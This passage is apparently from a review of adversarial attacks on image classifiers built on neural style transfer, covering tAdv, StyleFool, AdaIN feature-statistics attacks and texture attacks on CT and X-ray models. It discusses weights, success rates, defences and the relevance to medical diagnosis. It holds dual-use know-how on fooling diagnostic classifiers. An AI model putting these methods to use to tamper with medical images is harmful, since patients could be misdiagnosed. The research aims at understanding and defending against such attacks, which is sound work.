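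The toy example omits most of the difficulty of the real problem. A real image has many thousands of values, and the three gradients generally point in different directions. A real style image may push the scan along the boundary or away from it, rather than always towards it as in the toy. The real style loss contains fourth powers of the features, so there can be many resting points. The gradient of the classifier loss also changes as the wrong diagnosis becomes more probable.

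The toy example also omits a second boundary, beyond which an image's original label is no longer correct. If that boundary were at 0.06, every image in the example that fooled the classifier would already be past it. The objective does not measure where this boundary is.

### Weights and step size

Gatys and colleagues showed the effect of the weights by stylising one photograph with ratios of content weight to style weight from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. The lowest ratio produced a texture with hardly any of the photograph left, while the highest kept the photograph easy to recognise but made the style weak. They used ratios between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³ for most of their paintings. For a more realistic task, giving a daytime photograph of London the look of New York at night, they used 10⁻².

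Other implementations use very different weights. *Optimization and Mobile Deployment for Anthropocene Neural Style Transfer* (2026) fixed the content weight at 1 and tested style weights of 2, 5 and 8. At a weight of 8, blocky artefacts and noise obscured the shapes in the picture. *Automated Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2019) recommends a style weight of 100 for the same content weight, and a weight of 10,000 on a separate term that keeps the result photographic.

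Li and colleagues handled this by comparing gradients instead of weights. For each version of the style loss, they chose by hand a weight that gave the style and content gradients the same order of magnitude, then varied a balance factor from there. In an attack that starts from the original image, this comparison isn't possible until the image has changed, because the content gradient is initially zero.

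The step size determines how quickly the image approaches its resting point and whether it gets there. In the toy example with $a = 10$, $x$ crosses the boundary in three steps with a step size of 0.05 and in 19 steps with a step size of 0.01. Above about 0.18, each step overshoots by more than the last and $x$ never settles.

Overshooting can also produce a misleading success. With $a = 20$ and a step size of 0.09, the first step moves $x$ to 0.09, past the boundary, and the second brings it back to about 0.01. It then oscillates before settling at 0.048, on the side of the correct diagnosis. An attack that stops as soon as the diagnosis changes would count this as a success after one step. The image at that step does fool the classifier, but it crossed the boundary because of the step size, not because style and content balance there.

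*Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics* (Yeh, Tang and colleagues, 2019) measures the trade-off across many images. Its effectiveness score compares the feature distributions of the stylised image and the style image. Its coherence score runs an edge detector on the stylised image and compares the result with outlines people drew on the original. The paper then adjusts both scores to predict which of two stylised images people would choose.

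The best methods formed a frontier, on which any gain in style meant some loss of content. The style weight had relatively little effect on either score, and the choice of style image explained most of the variation. This is compatible with the dramatic pictures from Gatys and colleagues, who varied the ratio of the style and content weights a thousandfold but used a single pair of images. Two studies of a style attack can therefore get very different results from the same settings if they use different style images, and Yeh and colleagues warn experimenters against picking their own style images.

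They also found that the method of Gatys and colleagues becomes unstable at high style weights, possibly because certain transformations of the features leave the style loss unchanged. A good and a poor result can therefore have about the same loss, so an attacker could not tell which one the attack was producing by watching the loss fall.

Content preservation was harder to measure than style. The adjusted effectiveness score predicted people's choices about 87% of the time, compared with 69% for the coherence score and 50% for guessing. The coherence score also depends only on the outlines of objects, so it could stay the same when a faint shadow inside a lung is lost.

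### The starting point and the number of iterations

In the toy example, $x$ settles at the same value wherever it starts. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for real images. Gatys and colleagues started from noise, from the photograph and from the painting, and concluded that the starting image biased the layout somewhat but had no strong effect on the outcome. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Nikulin and Novak, 2016) made the same comparison with runs of 500 iterations and reported that the starting image had a "tremendous influence". Starting from the photograph preserved most of its content, while starting from the painting left objects from the painting in the result.

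Both conclusions rest on a few example pictures, and the two groups may partly disagree about what counts as a strong effect. The question is easier to settle for an attack on a medical image, because the attacker normally starts from the original and stops after a few small steps. The result will therefore resemble the original, regardless of how it would look after a thousand steps.

Stopping early also makes failures ambiguous. Nikulin and Novak point out that if a run starts from the content image and nothing seems to change, either the content weight is too high or the learning rate (the step size) is too small. The toy example shows both cases. With $a = 20$, the image never crosses the boundary. With $a = 10$ and a step size of 0.001, it has reached only 0.013 after 14 steps, but it would cross eventually. An auditor who saw only the unchanged diagnosis could not tell whether the classifier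 was robust or the run was too short.

Ordinary stylisation takes far more iterations than an attack needs. *Automated Deep Photo Style Transfer* reports a minimum of 1,000 when starting from the content image, good results at about 2,000 and negligible gains after 4,000. Counts from different papers are only roughly comparable because progress per iteration can vary greatly between optimisers. Gatys and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses it to choose the direction and length of each step. In the toy example, an optimiser using the exact curvature would go from 0 to 0.091 in one step.

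### Choosing the style image

The style image determines the direction in which the style loss moves the original image and how far it can move it. In the toy example, moving the style from $x = 1$ to $x = 0.5$ halves the resting point, from 0.091 to 0.045, and the attack fails. A style image that resembles the original therefore produces a less visible change but a weaker attack, unless its texture happens to shift the image towards the wrong class.

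*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacked classifiers of short videos. It reduced the first frame of each video to a few representative colours and looked for style images with similar colours. For targeted attacks, it also favoured style images that the classifier confidently assigned to the intended wrong class. It first stylised the video without a classifier loss, then searched for the remaining change by querying the classifier, which returned only its top label and that label's confidence. The two stages were separate partly because stylisation and attack needed very different learning rates and numbers of iterations, which made a single combined loss hard to tune.

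In the untargeted attacks, half the stylised videos fooled the classifier before the second stage sent any queries. Overall, StyleFool needed 43% and 83% fewer queries than two earlier video attacks.

### tAdv: texture without a content loss

tAdv, the texture attack in Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, relies on the style image and on early stopping to such an extent that it has no content loss. It minimises

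$$w_{texture}\,L_{texture} + w_{class}\,L_{classifier} ,$$

starting from the original image, with VGG-19 as the feature extractor. The classifier loss is the usual $-\log p_t$ for a chosen wrong class.

The texture loss replaces the ordinary Gram matrix with a cross-layer one, which Yeh and colleagues had also studied. It multiplies the channels of one layer by those of the next style layer down, after enlarging the coarser maps to match the finer ones:

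$$G^{m,n}_{ij} = \sum_{p} f^{m}_{i,p}\,\left(U f^{n}\right)_{j,p} .$$

Here $f^m$ holds the features of the finer layer $m$, $U$ enlarges those of the coarser layer $n$, and $p$ runs over the positions. Suppose a coarse channel responds only in the left of its two positions, so its map is (1, 0), which $U$ enlarges to (1, 1, 0, 0). A fine channel's map is (1, 1, 0, 0) in one image and (1, 0, 1, 0) in another. The ordinary Gram entries are the same for both images, 2 for the fine channel and 1 for the coarse one. The cross-layer entry is 2 for the first image and 1 for the second, because the small pattern lies entirely inside the large one only in the first. *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018) argues that cross-layer matrices copy some styles better because ordinary ones match how often small and medium patterns occur, but not whether they occur together.

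Bhattad and colleagues also divide each squared difference by the standard deviation of the altered image's Gram entries. They say this stops the result from looking like a painting, but their ablations vary only the weights and the style image, so the division's contribution is unknown.

Without a content loss, nothing pulls the image back. Setting $a = 0$ in the toy model moves the resting point to 1, the full style, and 14 steps of 0.05 take the image half the distance. Bhattad and colleagues likewise report that their images turn into artwork if the attack runs without a limit, so they stop after 14 L-BFGS steps. A longer version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps and stops after any round in which the classifier's confidence in the wrong class exceeds 0.9.

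The attack was tested with three ways of choosing the style image: at random, at random from the target class, and as the target-class image whose features are nearest to the original's. The nearest image gave the most realistic pictures, with fewer artefacts as the texture weight rose, but it did not improve the success rate. On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 99.67% of the time with random style images and 97.99% with the nearest ones.

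The nearest-image rule suits everyday photographs, where a lighthouse with the texture of a nautilus shell is still a lighthouse. It is riskier for medical images. If the original X-ray shows pneumonia and the attacker wants the classifier to answer "normal", the rule selects the most similar healthy X-ray, and the main difference may be the pneumonia itself. The texture loss would then directly alter the evidence of the disease.

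#### Success rates and the two weights

The tests used ImageNet photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, from ten very different classes such as tarantula, umbrella and pretzel. At a texture weight of 250 and a classifier weight of 10⁻³, targeted attacks with full access to the classifier succeeded on 97.99% of images for ResNet-50, 99.50% for VGG-19 and 99.72% for DenseNet-121. Another table gives 99.00% for ResNet-50 at the same weights. An ablation on ResNet-50 measured how success depends on the two weights.

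| Classifier weight | Texture 250 | Texture 500 | Texture 750 | Texture 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.88% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| 10⁻³ | 97.99% | 99.27% | 99.66% | 99.50% |
| 10⁻² | 96.26% | 95.42% | 96.32% | 96.59% |

In the first column, where there is no classifier loss, copying the texture of a well-chosen image alone produced the desired wrong answer a quarter of the time, even though ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes. Adding a tiny classifier loss raised this to nearly 100%.

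The other columns should be read with more caution. At texture weights of 500 and above, the first two rows agree to two decimal places. Such a small classifier loss may have no effect at these weights, but it had an enormous effect at 250, so a copying error seems at least as likely. If the first row is correct, texture alone succeeds on 99.61% of images at a weight of 500, which is a much stronger claim than the 25% and deserves a repeat experiment. The table also gives little support to the paper's claim that a higher texture weight improves success, since the second row falls steadily from left to right.

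Success dropped sharply when Bhattad and colleagues tried the images on a network other than the one they were made for. Between 20% and 35% of the images still fooled the second network, depending on the pair. Images made for ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 in 24.5% of cases and VGG-19 in 34.8%, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for the basic iterative method (BIM), a bounded-noise attack closely related to PGD.

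tAdv may have an advantage against VGG-19 in particular, because it measures texture in a VGG-19. Images made for DenseNet-121 also transferred better to VGG-19 than to ResNet-50. If this explanation is right, the transfer rate against a medical classifier would depend partly on how closely that classifier resembles the feature extractor.

#### The user study and the defences

To test realism, Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an altered photograph beside its original for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. Across all the attacks, 598 workers took part. A score of 0.5 would mean that people could not tell the two apart, and tAdv scored 0.433 at a texture weight of 250. The researchers conclude that workers had a hard time distinguishing the images, which is fair, but workers still picked the original more often than the altered version. Chance is very unlikely to explain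 the gap, since there were 600 pairs per attack and at least ten workers per pair.

The largest change to any pixel in these tAdv images averaged 0.198 of the full range, or about 50 brightness levels out of 255. When Bhattad and colleagues loosened the bound on BIM until its largest change was similar, at 0.21, its score fell from about 0.50 to 0.355. This suggests that people tolerate structured texture better than noise, but part of tAdv's advantage may be that it changed the photographs less overall. By the paper's measure of overall change (the $L_2$ norm), the noisy images differed from their originals by 0.118 and the tAdv images by only 0.041.

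The defence tests used images made to attack an undefended ResNet-50, and either processed them before classification or gave them to another network. The table shows how often the classifier was still wrong.

| Test | tAdv | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 32.9% | 12.7% |
| Colours reduced to 5 bits | 89.7% | 86.7% |
| Colours reduced to 4 bits | 62.8% | 28.6% |
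| Smoothing over 2 × 2 pixels | 54.9% | 34.3% |
| Smoothing over 3 × 3 pixels | 38.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 2.1% | 1.4% |

tAdv survived every kind of processing better than BIM did, though JPEG compression alone undid about two thirds of the attacks. Bhattad and colleagues describe the changes that tAdv makes as mostly high-frequency, meaning fine detail, which is the part of an image that compression and smoothing remove.

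According to the abstract, the attacks also work against an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained with adversarial examples, but the evidence for tAdv is thin. Its success rate against that model was 2.1%, or 6.9% in the strongest setting. A companion attack in the same paper, which changes colours instead of texture, reached 19.4%. The low figures don't show that adversarial training stops tAdv, because the images were aimed at a different network and only 10.9% of them fooled an ordinary ResNet-152. A proper test would run the attack directly against the defended model.

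### Substituting the style of another class

The 2022 preprint *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* copies style from the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. It restores the content loss and drops the classifier loss. The paper starts from the idea that classifiers learn associations with things other than the object. For example, a classifier labelled a picture of an empty forest "deer" because deer in the training set often stood in forests.

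To find style images that carry such associations strongly, the attack uses two auxiliary models, one trained only on robust features, which survive small adversarial changes, and one trained only on non-robust features, which do not. It favours images that both models confidently assign to the target class. The optimiser then lowers the style loss and stops when the content loss leaves a set range or the style loss no longer falls. This rule limits the change in content directly, whereas tAdv limits only the number of steps, and neither rule takes into account what a person would see.

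Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, show how success rises with the style weight and then levels off. Raising it from 10,000 to 80,000 took the success rate on a ResNet-18 from 51.0% to 86.1%, and going on to 100,000 brought it down slightly, to 85.0%. The damage to the content grew throughout. (The preprint's text calls the style weight β, but its tables call it α.)

Targeted attacks on the same network succeeded 64.6% of the time on average, but the rate was 90.6% when the target class was frogs, which have a distinctive texture, and 47.1% when it was dogs. Medical diagnoses often differ more subtly than frogs and dogs do, so there is some reason to expect targeted attacks to be weaker on scans.

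Untargeted attacks did better and remained effective against adversarial training. They cut the accuracy of a model trained on PGD examples from 83.5% to 21.7%, while PGD itself cut it only to 46.1%. The preprint reports this as a 78.3% success rate, but that figure includes images the model had already misclassified. Excluding those images, the success rate is about 74%.

The attack also transferred far better than tAdv, with success rates of about 90% to 99.7% across four architectures, but the comparison is unfair. Any of nine wrong classes counted as a success here, while tAdv targeted one particular class out of 1,000. This attack also never used the target classifier's gradients, so it could not overfit to that classifier.

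High transfer between classifiers could also result from a style weight high enough to destroy the object in the picture, since every classifier would then get it wrong, and so would a person. The preprint discusses whether its images change people's judgements, but offers only sample pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and the assertion that the objects remain recognisable. It reports no test with human participants, so readers can't tell from its success rates how many images fooled the classifier and how many no longer showed the original object.

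## Attacks that shift feature means and variances

A simpler definition of style than the Gram matrix uses only the mean and variance of each feature channel and ignores how the channels relate to one another. An attacker who uses this definition has far fewer numbers to adjust than there are pixels in an image, and can easily limit how much each one changes.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

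Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, introduced AdaIN to make style transfer fast. Earlier fast methods usually tied a network to a fixed set of styles, whereas theirs accepts any style image. AdaIN takes the original image's feature maps at one layer and gives each channel the mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) that the same channel has in the style image:

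$$\text{AdaIN}(P,S)_{ik} = \sigma_i(S)\,\frac{P_{ik}-\mu_i(P)}{\sigma_i(P)} + \mu_i(S) .$$

Here $P_{ik}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $k$ in the original image, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions in the original image ($P$) or the style image ($S$).

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 in the original image, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2. In the style image, the same channel has the values 2, 4, 2 and 4, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. The formula subtracts 2 from each original value, divides by 2, multiplies by 1 and adds 3, which gives 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. The peak is still at the fifth position, but it is now 2.5 above the other values instead of 5. If this channel responded to small nodules, AdaIN would have kept the nodule in place and halved its contrast.

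AdaIN produces feature maps, so a second network has to turn them back into an image. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) describes a design that uses the first few layers of VGG-19 as an encoder and a decoder with the same structure in reverse, which learns to produce an image from the altered features.

### What the mean and variance keep and lose

Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix combines a channel's mean and variance into one number. The entry equals the number of positions times $(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)$, which is 5 × (4 + 4) = 40 for the original channel in the example. A channel with the value √8, about 2.83, at all five positions has the same diagonal entry, although it has no peak. The variance distinguishes the two channels, since it is 4 for the original and 0 for the constant one.

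The mean and variance of each channel leave out the Gram matrix's off-diagonal entries, which show which channels respond together. If one channel responds to dark spots and another to bright rims, their means and variances show how much of each feature is present, but not whether the rims surround the spots. A layer with 512 channels has 1,024 means and standard deviations, while its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Li and colleagues got good results with only the means and standard deviations, which suggests that stylisation often doesn't need the information about which channels respond together.

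AdaIN preserves the original image's correlations between channels instead of copying the style image's. It stretches and shifts each channel separately, which leaves the correlation between any two channels unchanged unless one of them is completely flat in the style image. At the layer where it acts, AdaIN can therefore strengthen or weaken features but can't rearrange them, whereas an attack that matches Gram matrices can bring together features that were apart in the original.

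Both definitions of style ignore position, which Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) regard as an advantage for an attacker in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. Targeted attacks in feature space typically compared the attacked image, position by position, with an image of the wrong class. This is unnecessarily strict, because a picture shows a cat whether the animal is on the left or the right. Gao and colleagues' attacks compare statistics of the feature maps instead. On a scan, position often matters for the diagnosis, so two images with similar statistics may differ in ways that a radiologist considers decisive.

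### How the attack works

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, used this definition of style to attack image classifiers. Their encoder is a pretrained VGG-19 up to layer relu4_1 for ImageNet photographs, and up to relu2_1 for the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They first train a decoder by taking two training images of the same class, using AdaIN to give the features of one the statistics of the other, and having the decoder turn the result into an image.

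They pair images within a class because they assume that such images share their content and differ only in style. This is only roughly true even of photographs of spaniels. Two chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" may differ in how much of the lung is diseased, and a decoder trained on such pairs could treat part of that difference as style.

The attack itself keeps the encoder and decoder fixed. The encoder computes the original image's features, and the attack gives each channel two factors, $r_i$ for its standard deviation and $m_i$ for its mean:

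$$\tilde{P}_{ik} = r_i\left(P_{ik}-\mu_i\right) + m_i\,\mu_i, \qquad e^{-\epsilon} \leq r_i,\, m_i \leq e^{\epsilon} .$$

All the factors start at 1. The decoder generates an image from the altered features $\tilde{P}$, and the target classifier evaluates it. The attack then backpropagates the classifier loss through the classifier and the decoder, and the optimiser adjusts the factors before the next round. At relu4_1, the attack adjusts 1,024 factors, compared with about 150,000 pixel values for PGD on a standard ImageNet photograph.

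The bound $\epsilon$ limits the factors but doesn't directly limit the pixels. Xu and colleagues set it to ln 1.5 for untargeted attacks, which keeps every factor between 2/3 and 1.5, and to ln 2 for targeted ones, which keeps every factor between 1/2 and 2. The factor $r_i$ multiplies the standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 multiplies the variance by 2.25, although they call $r_i$ a change in variance.

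In the channel from the AdaIN example, the untargeted bound would allow $r = 2/3$ and $m = 1.5$. The four low values would become 2.33 and the peak 5.67, reducing the contrast from 5 to 3.33. The targeted bound would let the attack halve the contrast. The same limit applies to every channel, whether it responds to background colour or to the sign the diagnosis depends on.

Xu and colleagues also use a content loss, but theirs compares the features of the decoded image with the altered features $\tilde{P}$, whereas Duan and colleagues use the features of the original image. The loss therefore makes the decoded image match the altered features, and only the bound on the factors keeps it near the original.

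This version of the attack needs no style image. In another version, the attacker supplies several images as style prototypes and searches for the most harmful mixture of their statistics. Xu and colleagues report that the two versions perform similarly. Both require the target classifier's gradients, and Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on the classifier's own training images. An outsider would have trouble obtaining the gradients or the images from a hospital.

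### What changes in the image

Xu and colleagues found that changing only the means mostly affected the background and overall colour tone, while changing only the standard deviations affected the shapes of objects and their relative colours. With a deeper encoder, the attack altered outlines and textures as well as colours. The attack keeps the pattern within each feature map, but this doesn't guarantee that objects in the picture keep their shape. That could matter for a medical image if a lesion's outline helps to show whether it is malignant.

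The decoder also alters the image before any attack. On ImageNet, encoding and decoding a photograph changed the most-affected pixel by 0.88 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.86 for the full untargeted attack. The $L_2$ norm of the change was 44.67 for the decoder alone and 54.89 for the attack. Most of the pixel change therefore seems to come from imperfect reconstruction. Spaniels and balloons remain recognisable after decoding, but a decoder working from 28 by 28 feature maps might easily lose a cluster of tiny calcifications.

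Xu and colleagues report that, despite these large pixel changes, the attack moves an image about as far in feature space as PGD does, with $L_2$ distances of 236 and 227 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. This comparison is much less informative than it looks because, before measuring the distance, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which removes the two statistics that the attack changes. If the decoder were perfect, the measured distance would be zero for any choice of factors. The decoder alone produces a distance of 214, so most of the 236 comes from the decoder's error in redrawing the image.

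### Success and realism

Xu and colleagues report a 100% success rate on an undefended ResNet-50 in comparisons with other attacks. They also tested how people's judgements changed with the strength of the attack, using the same three-second comparison as Bhattad and colleagues, in which 50% means that people can't tell the images apart. They used 50 pairs of images at each of 11 strengths, and ten people judged each pair, for 110 participants in total. The table gives the results for six of the strengths.

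| Largest factor allowed | Classifier accuracy | Altered image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (decoder only) | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| 1.1 | 51.6% | 48.6% |
| 1.2 | 23.4% | 38.0% |
| 1.3 | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| 1.4 | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 35.8% |

Across all 11 strengths, participants chose the altered image 41.9% of the time, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack is "largely imperceptible". That average includes the decoder-only images and several weak attacks. At strength 1.5, which the researchers use for untargeted attacks elsewhere, participants chose the altered image 35.8% of the time. With 500 judgements, that is too far below 50% to be explained by chance.

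The weaker attacks are more worrying. At a factor of 1.15, accuracy fell to 42.2%, while people chose the altered image 49.0% of the time. An attacker could therefore cause many errors with changes that people didn't notice in three seconds. A radiologist would normally look longer, but would not have the original image for comparison.

In separate tests, people compared images from two attacks. They preferred images from Xu and colleagues' feature-statistics attack to those from Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack in 67% of comparisons. This result doesn't show whether the feature-statistics attack's images look better than tAdv's. People preferred PGD's images to Xu and colleagues' by 60% to 40%. Xu and colleagues call the quality of the two comparable, and their attack succeeded more often than PGD on the defended network used for this test, at 88% compared with 58%.

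### Defences built for pixel noise

The "The Odds are Odd" detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the activations near the network's output change in a way that suggests an attack. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.61% of PGD images, 0.95% of unaltered images and only 0.04% of style-attack images. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.3% of style-attack images and 19.2% of unaltered ones, so it was of little use against the style attack there either. A second detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, missed most images from both attacks.

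Xu and colleagues then attacked models designed to resist pixel noise. Madry, TRADES, Adaption and Denoise use forms of adversarial training, and Pixel-DP certifies for each image that small pixel changes can't alter the model's prediction. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Defence and dataset | Unaltered | Decoder only | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption, SVHN | 84.8% | 84.8% | 52.8% | 2.6% |
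| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 77.4% | 41.4% | 7.1% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 54.0% | 8.6% |
| Pixel-DP, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Denoise, ImageNet (targeted) | 61.3% | 64.7% | 42.6% | 11.4% |
| Denoise, ImageNet (untargeted) | 61.3% | 64.0% | 12.5% | 1.3% |

In the decoder-only control column, redrawing the images hardly reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it, so the classifiers' errors must come almost entirely from the changed means and standard deviations.

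Against the Madry model, PGD changed no pixel by more than about 0.03 of the brightness range, while the style attack changed some by 0.27. The two attack columns are therefore not a fair comparison, and Xu and colleagues say they don't intend to claim that their attack is superior. These defences were not designed to stop changes that large. Their failure shows that robustness to small pixel changes does not extend to this kind of style change, which is a serious limitation if real attackers can use either.

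Training on style-attack images helped modestly. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 from 100% to 73.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.1% to 82.4%. A deeper network brought the success rate down to 66.4%. Training on PGD images left the success rate at 94.0%.

Xu and colleagues also trained a network on images from Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack. The texture attack's success rate fell from 100% to 66.2%, but Xu and colleagues' own attack still succeeded 95.7% of the time. When they trained on images from their own attack instead, the texture attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. A classifier trained to resist attacks based on one definition of style can therefore remain almost defenceless against attacks based on the other.

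### Changing an organ's texture in CT scans

All these tests used everyday images. Lee, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Segmentation Model via Transformation of Feature Statistics*, applied the approach to computed tomography (CT). They attacked a U-Net, a network widely used to outline organs. It is a segmentation model, which gives every pixel a label such as "liver" or "background" and makes no diagnosis. They used abdominal CT images with labels for 13 organs and blood vessels, apparently from a public challenge at MICCAI 2015, a medical imaging conference.

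The attack changes the texture statistics of an organ while keeping its shape. It uses the texture reformer, a fast style transfer method with five pretrained encoder-decoder pairs whose encoders are similar to VGG-19. Lee, Ju and colleagues rewrote the last three levels to transform the organ's statistics by adjustable factors, much as Xu and colleagues' attack does. Ordinary AdaIN would instead align those statistics with those of a style image. A preprocessing step stabilises the organs' pixel statistics, and a final step makes the output look more realistic.

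They compared it with FGSM, BIM and the attack from *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* (SMIA). SMIA was designed for medical images and draws the noisy image towards a blurred copy of itself to avoid a grainy appearance.

Physicians then judged the images without knowing how they had been made. The null hypothesis was that the new method's images looked no more realistic than those of the other methods. In their abstract, Lee, Ju and colleagues report that their images passed as realistic and were more convincing than those made with current techniques.

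This is better evidence than a survey of online workers, because physicians know what a CT scan should look like. But the hypotheses concern realism relative to other attacks, and an image could look much more realistic than one covered in visible noise and still look odd beside an untouched scan. Like Duan and colleagues' survey, the test measured realism and did not check whether the images still showed the same findings.

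Lee, Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the attack sometimes spoils the image. Factors below 1 can make the image darker than the original, even after the final adjustment. Other images contain white noise or blurring, which the researchers trace to regions without organ labels. Pixel values vary widely there, and the texture reformer can blend the values of bone with those of the organ. Bone is much brighter than soft tissue on CT, so even a little blending could leave obvious marks.

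They also used the altered images as extra training data, which raised the segmentation model's average score over the 13 structures from 0.411 to 0.443, where 1 is presumably perfect. Almost all of the gain came from four structures. The oesophagus and both adrenal glands rose from 0 to between 0.06 and 0.11, and the inferior vena cava, a large vein, rose from 0.535 to 0.641. The gallbladder's score fell from 0.180 to 0.163. The original model missed three of the 13 structures completely, which makes it a weak baseline, so a well-trained model might gain much less. In *Deep learning-based multi-organ CT segmentation with adversarial data augmentation*, Pan, Lo and colleagues (2023) had already proposed using adversarial changes to features in a similar way, to improve the outlining of organs before radiotherapy.

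### From segmentation to diagnosis

The CT study makes an attack on a diagnostic classifier more plausible because it shows that an attacker can alter an organ's texture statistics in a real scan, disrupt a medical network, and still produce images that physicians find fairly convincing. Classifiers may also be sensitive to such changes because of their structure. Many of them, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each of their last feature maps into one number before the final layer assigns a diagnosis. That number is the channel's mean, although it comes from the classifier's own last feature maps and not from the layer where the attack acts.

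Batch normalisation may add to the problem. At inference, batch normalisation layers rescale features with means and variances stored during training, so they don't correct for an image whose own statistics have shifted. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* reports that adversarial inputs tend to shift the distributions of these layers' outputs, which makes the stored statistics inaccurate.

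The study does not give a rate of wrong diagnoses. A segmentation attack succeeds when it makes the predicted outline less accurate, and we can't infer from a poor outline of the liver whether a classifier would call the liver healthy. Results can also differ between tasks. In the example images from *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, FGSM changed the grade of a retinal photograph and PGD did not, while on a lung CT scan PGD disrupted the segmentation and FGSM largely failed.

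The most important difference is whether the original label stays valid. If the attack keeps the liver's shape, the correct outline stays the same whatever happens to the texture. A diagnosis, however, may depend on the texture or brightness itself. Fat makes the liver darker on CT, so the darkening that Lee, Ju and colleagues list as a flaw in their images could make a healthy liver look fatty. A classifier that then reported fatty liver would be counted as fooled, although a radiologist viewing the same image might reasonably agree with it.

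## Attacks tested on medical image classifiers

The most direct test of a style attack on a medical classifier would be to optimise the content, style and classifier losses together for each diagnosed image, then count the wrong diagnoses. No published study seems to have done this. Duan and colleagues designed AdvCam to work this way, but tested it only on everyday objects and scenes. The CT attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Segmentation Model via Transformation of Feature Statistics* changed the texture of organs, but it targeted a segmentation model. The evidence on diagnostic classifiers therefore comes from related attacks that keep some form of classifier loss but replace the content or style loss.

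### Restyled slides as training data

Researchers have also optimised content and style losses on medical images for purposes other than attacks. *StyPath* (2020) restyled microscope slides of kidney tissue to train a classifier that detects antibody-mediated rejection of a transplant. The optimisation started from the original slide and used VGG-19 to compute both losses. Within 100 iterations, the image took on the colour and texture of the style slide but kept its tissue structure. The researchers settled on a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴ after an experienced kidney pathologist inspected sample images.

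They gave each restyled slide the label of its original and added it to the training set. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to about 88.5% with 300 restyled slides per class, then levelled off. The classifier may have relied partly on stain and colour, which would explain the gain, though extra training images of another kind might also have helped.

StyPath differs from the missing experiment only in lacking a classifier loss. It suggests that a specialist can find a weight at which a restyled slide still looks like the same tissue, but the pathologist approved that weight for ordinary stylisation. A classifier loss would push the optimisation towards textures that mislead the model, so the same weight might allow changes that the pathologist would reject.

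### Changing texture with a trained generator

Gu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation*, changed texture to attack classifiers of chest X-rays and dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They argue that most attacks were designed for everyday photographs and add noise across the whole image, which makes the attacks easier to see. They also argue that texture matters more in classifying medical images than the design of these attacks reflects.

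Gu and colleagues' attack combines two kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. CycleGAN translates images from one collection into the style of another without needing matched pairs. AdvGAN trains a generator to produce adversarial examples. In this attack, CycleGAN changes the texture and AdvGAN causes the wrong diagnosis, so AdvGAN replaces the classifier loss.

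CycleGAN has no content loss of the usual kind. Instead, it trains one generator $T$ to translate images from the first collection to the second and another, $R$, to translate them back. For an image $x$ from the first collection and $u$ from the second, the cycle-consistency loss is

$$L_{cycle} = \lVert R(T(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \lVert T(R(u)) - u \rVert_1 ,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. *Unsupervised Exemplar-Domain Aware Image-to-Image Translation* uses a loss of this form explicitly to preserve content, beside a separate style loss that compares channel means and standard deviations.

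Suppose a strip of lung has the brightness values 2, 2, 6 and 2, where the 6 is a nodule. If $T$ brightens every pixel by 1, the result is 3, 3, 7 and 3. The return generator can subtract 1 and recover the original exactly, so the loss for this image is zero. If $T$ erases the nodule and produces 3, 3, 3 and 3, the result no longer contains the information needed to restore it. The return generator may then output 2, 2, 2 and 2, which gives a loss of 4. Training to reduce this loss therefore makes $T$ less likely to discard anatomy.

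However, the loss only requires that the original be recoverable. $T$ could also produce 3, 3, 3.01 and 3. The return generator could then subtract 3 from each value, multiply by 400 and add 2, which restores the 6. The cycle loss is zero again, although no radiologist would see the nodule in the translated strip. An ordinary content loss compares the altered image with the original directly, so it is more likely to penalize a faded nodule.

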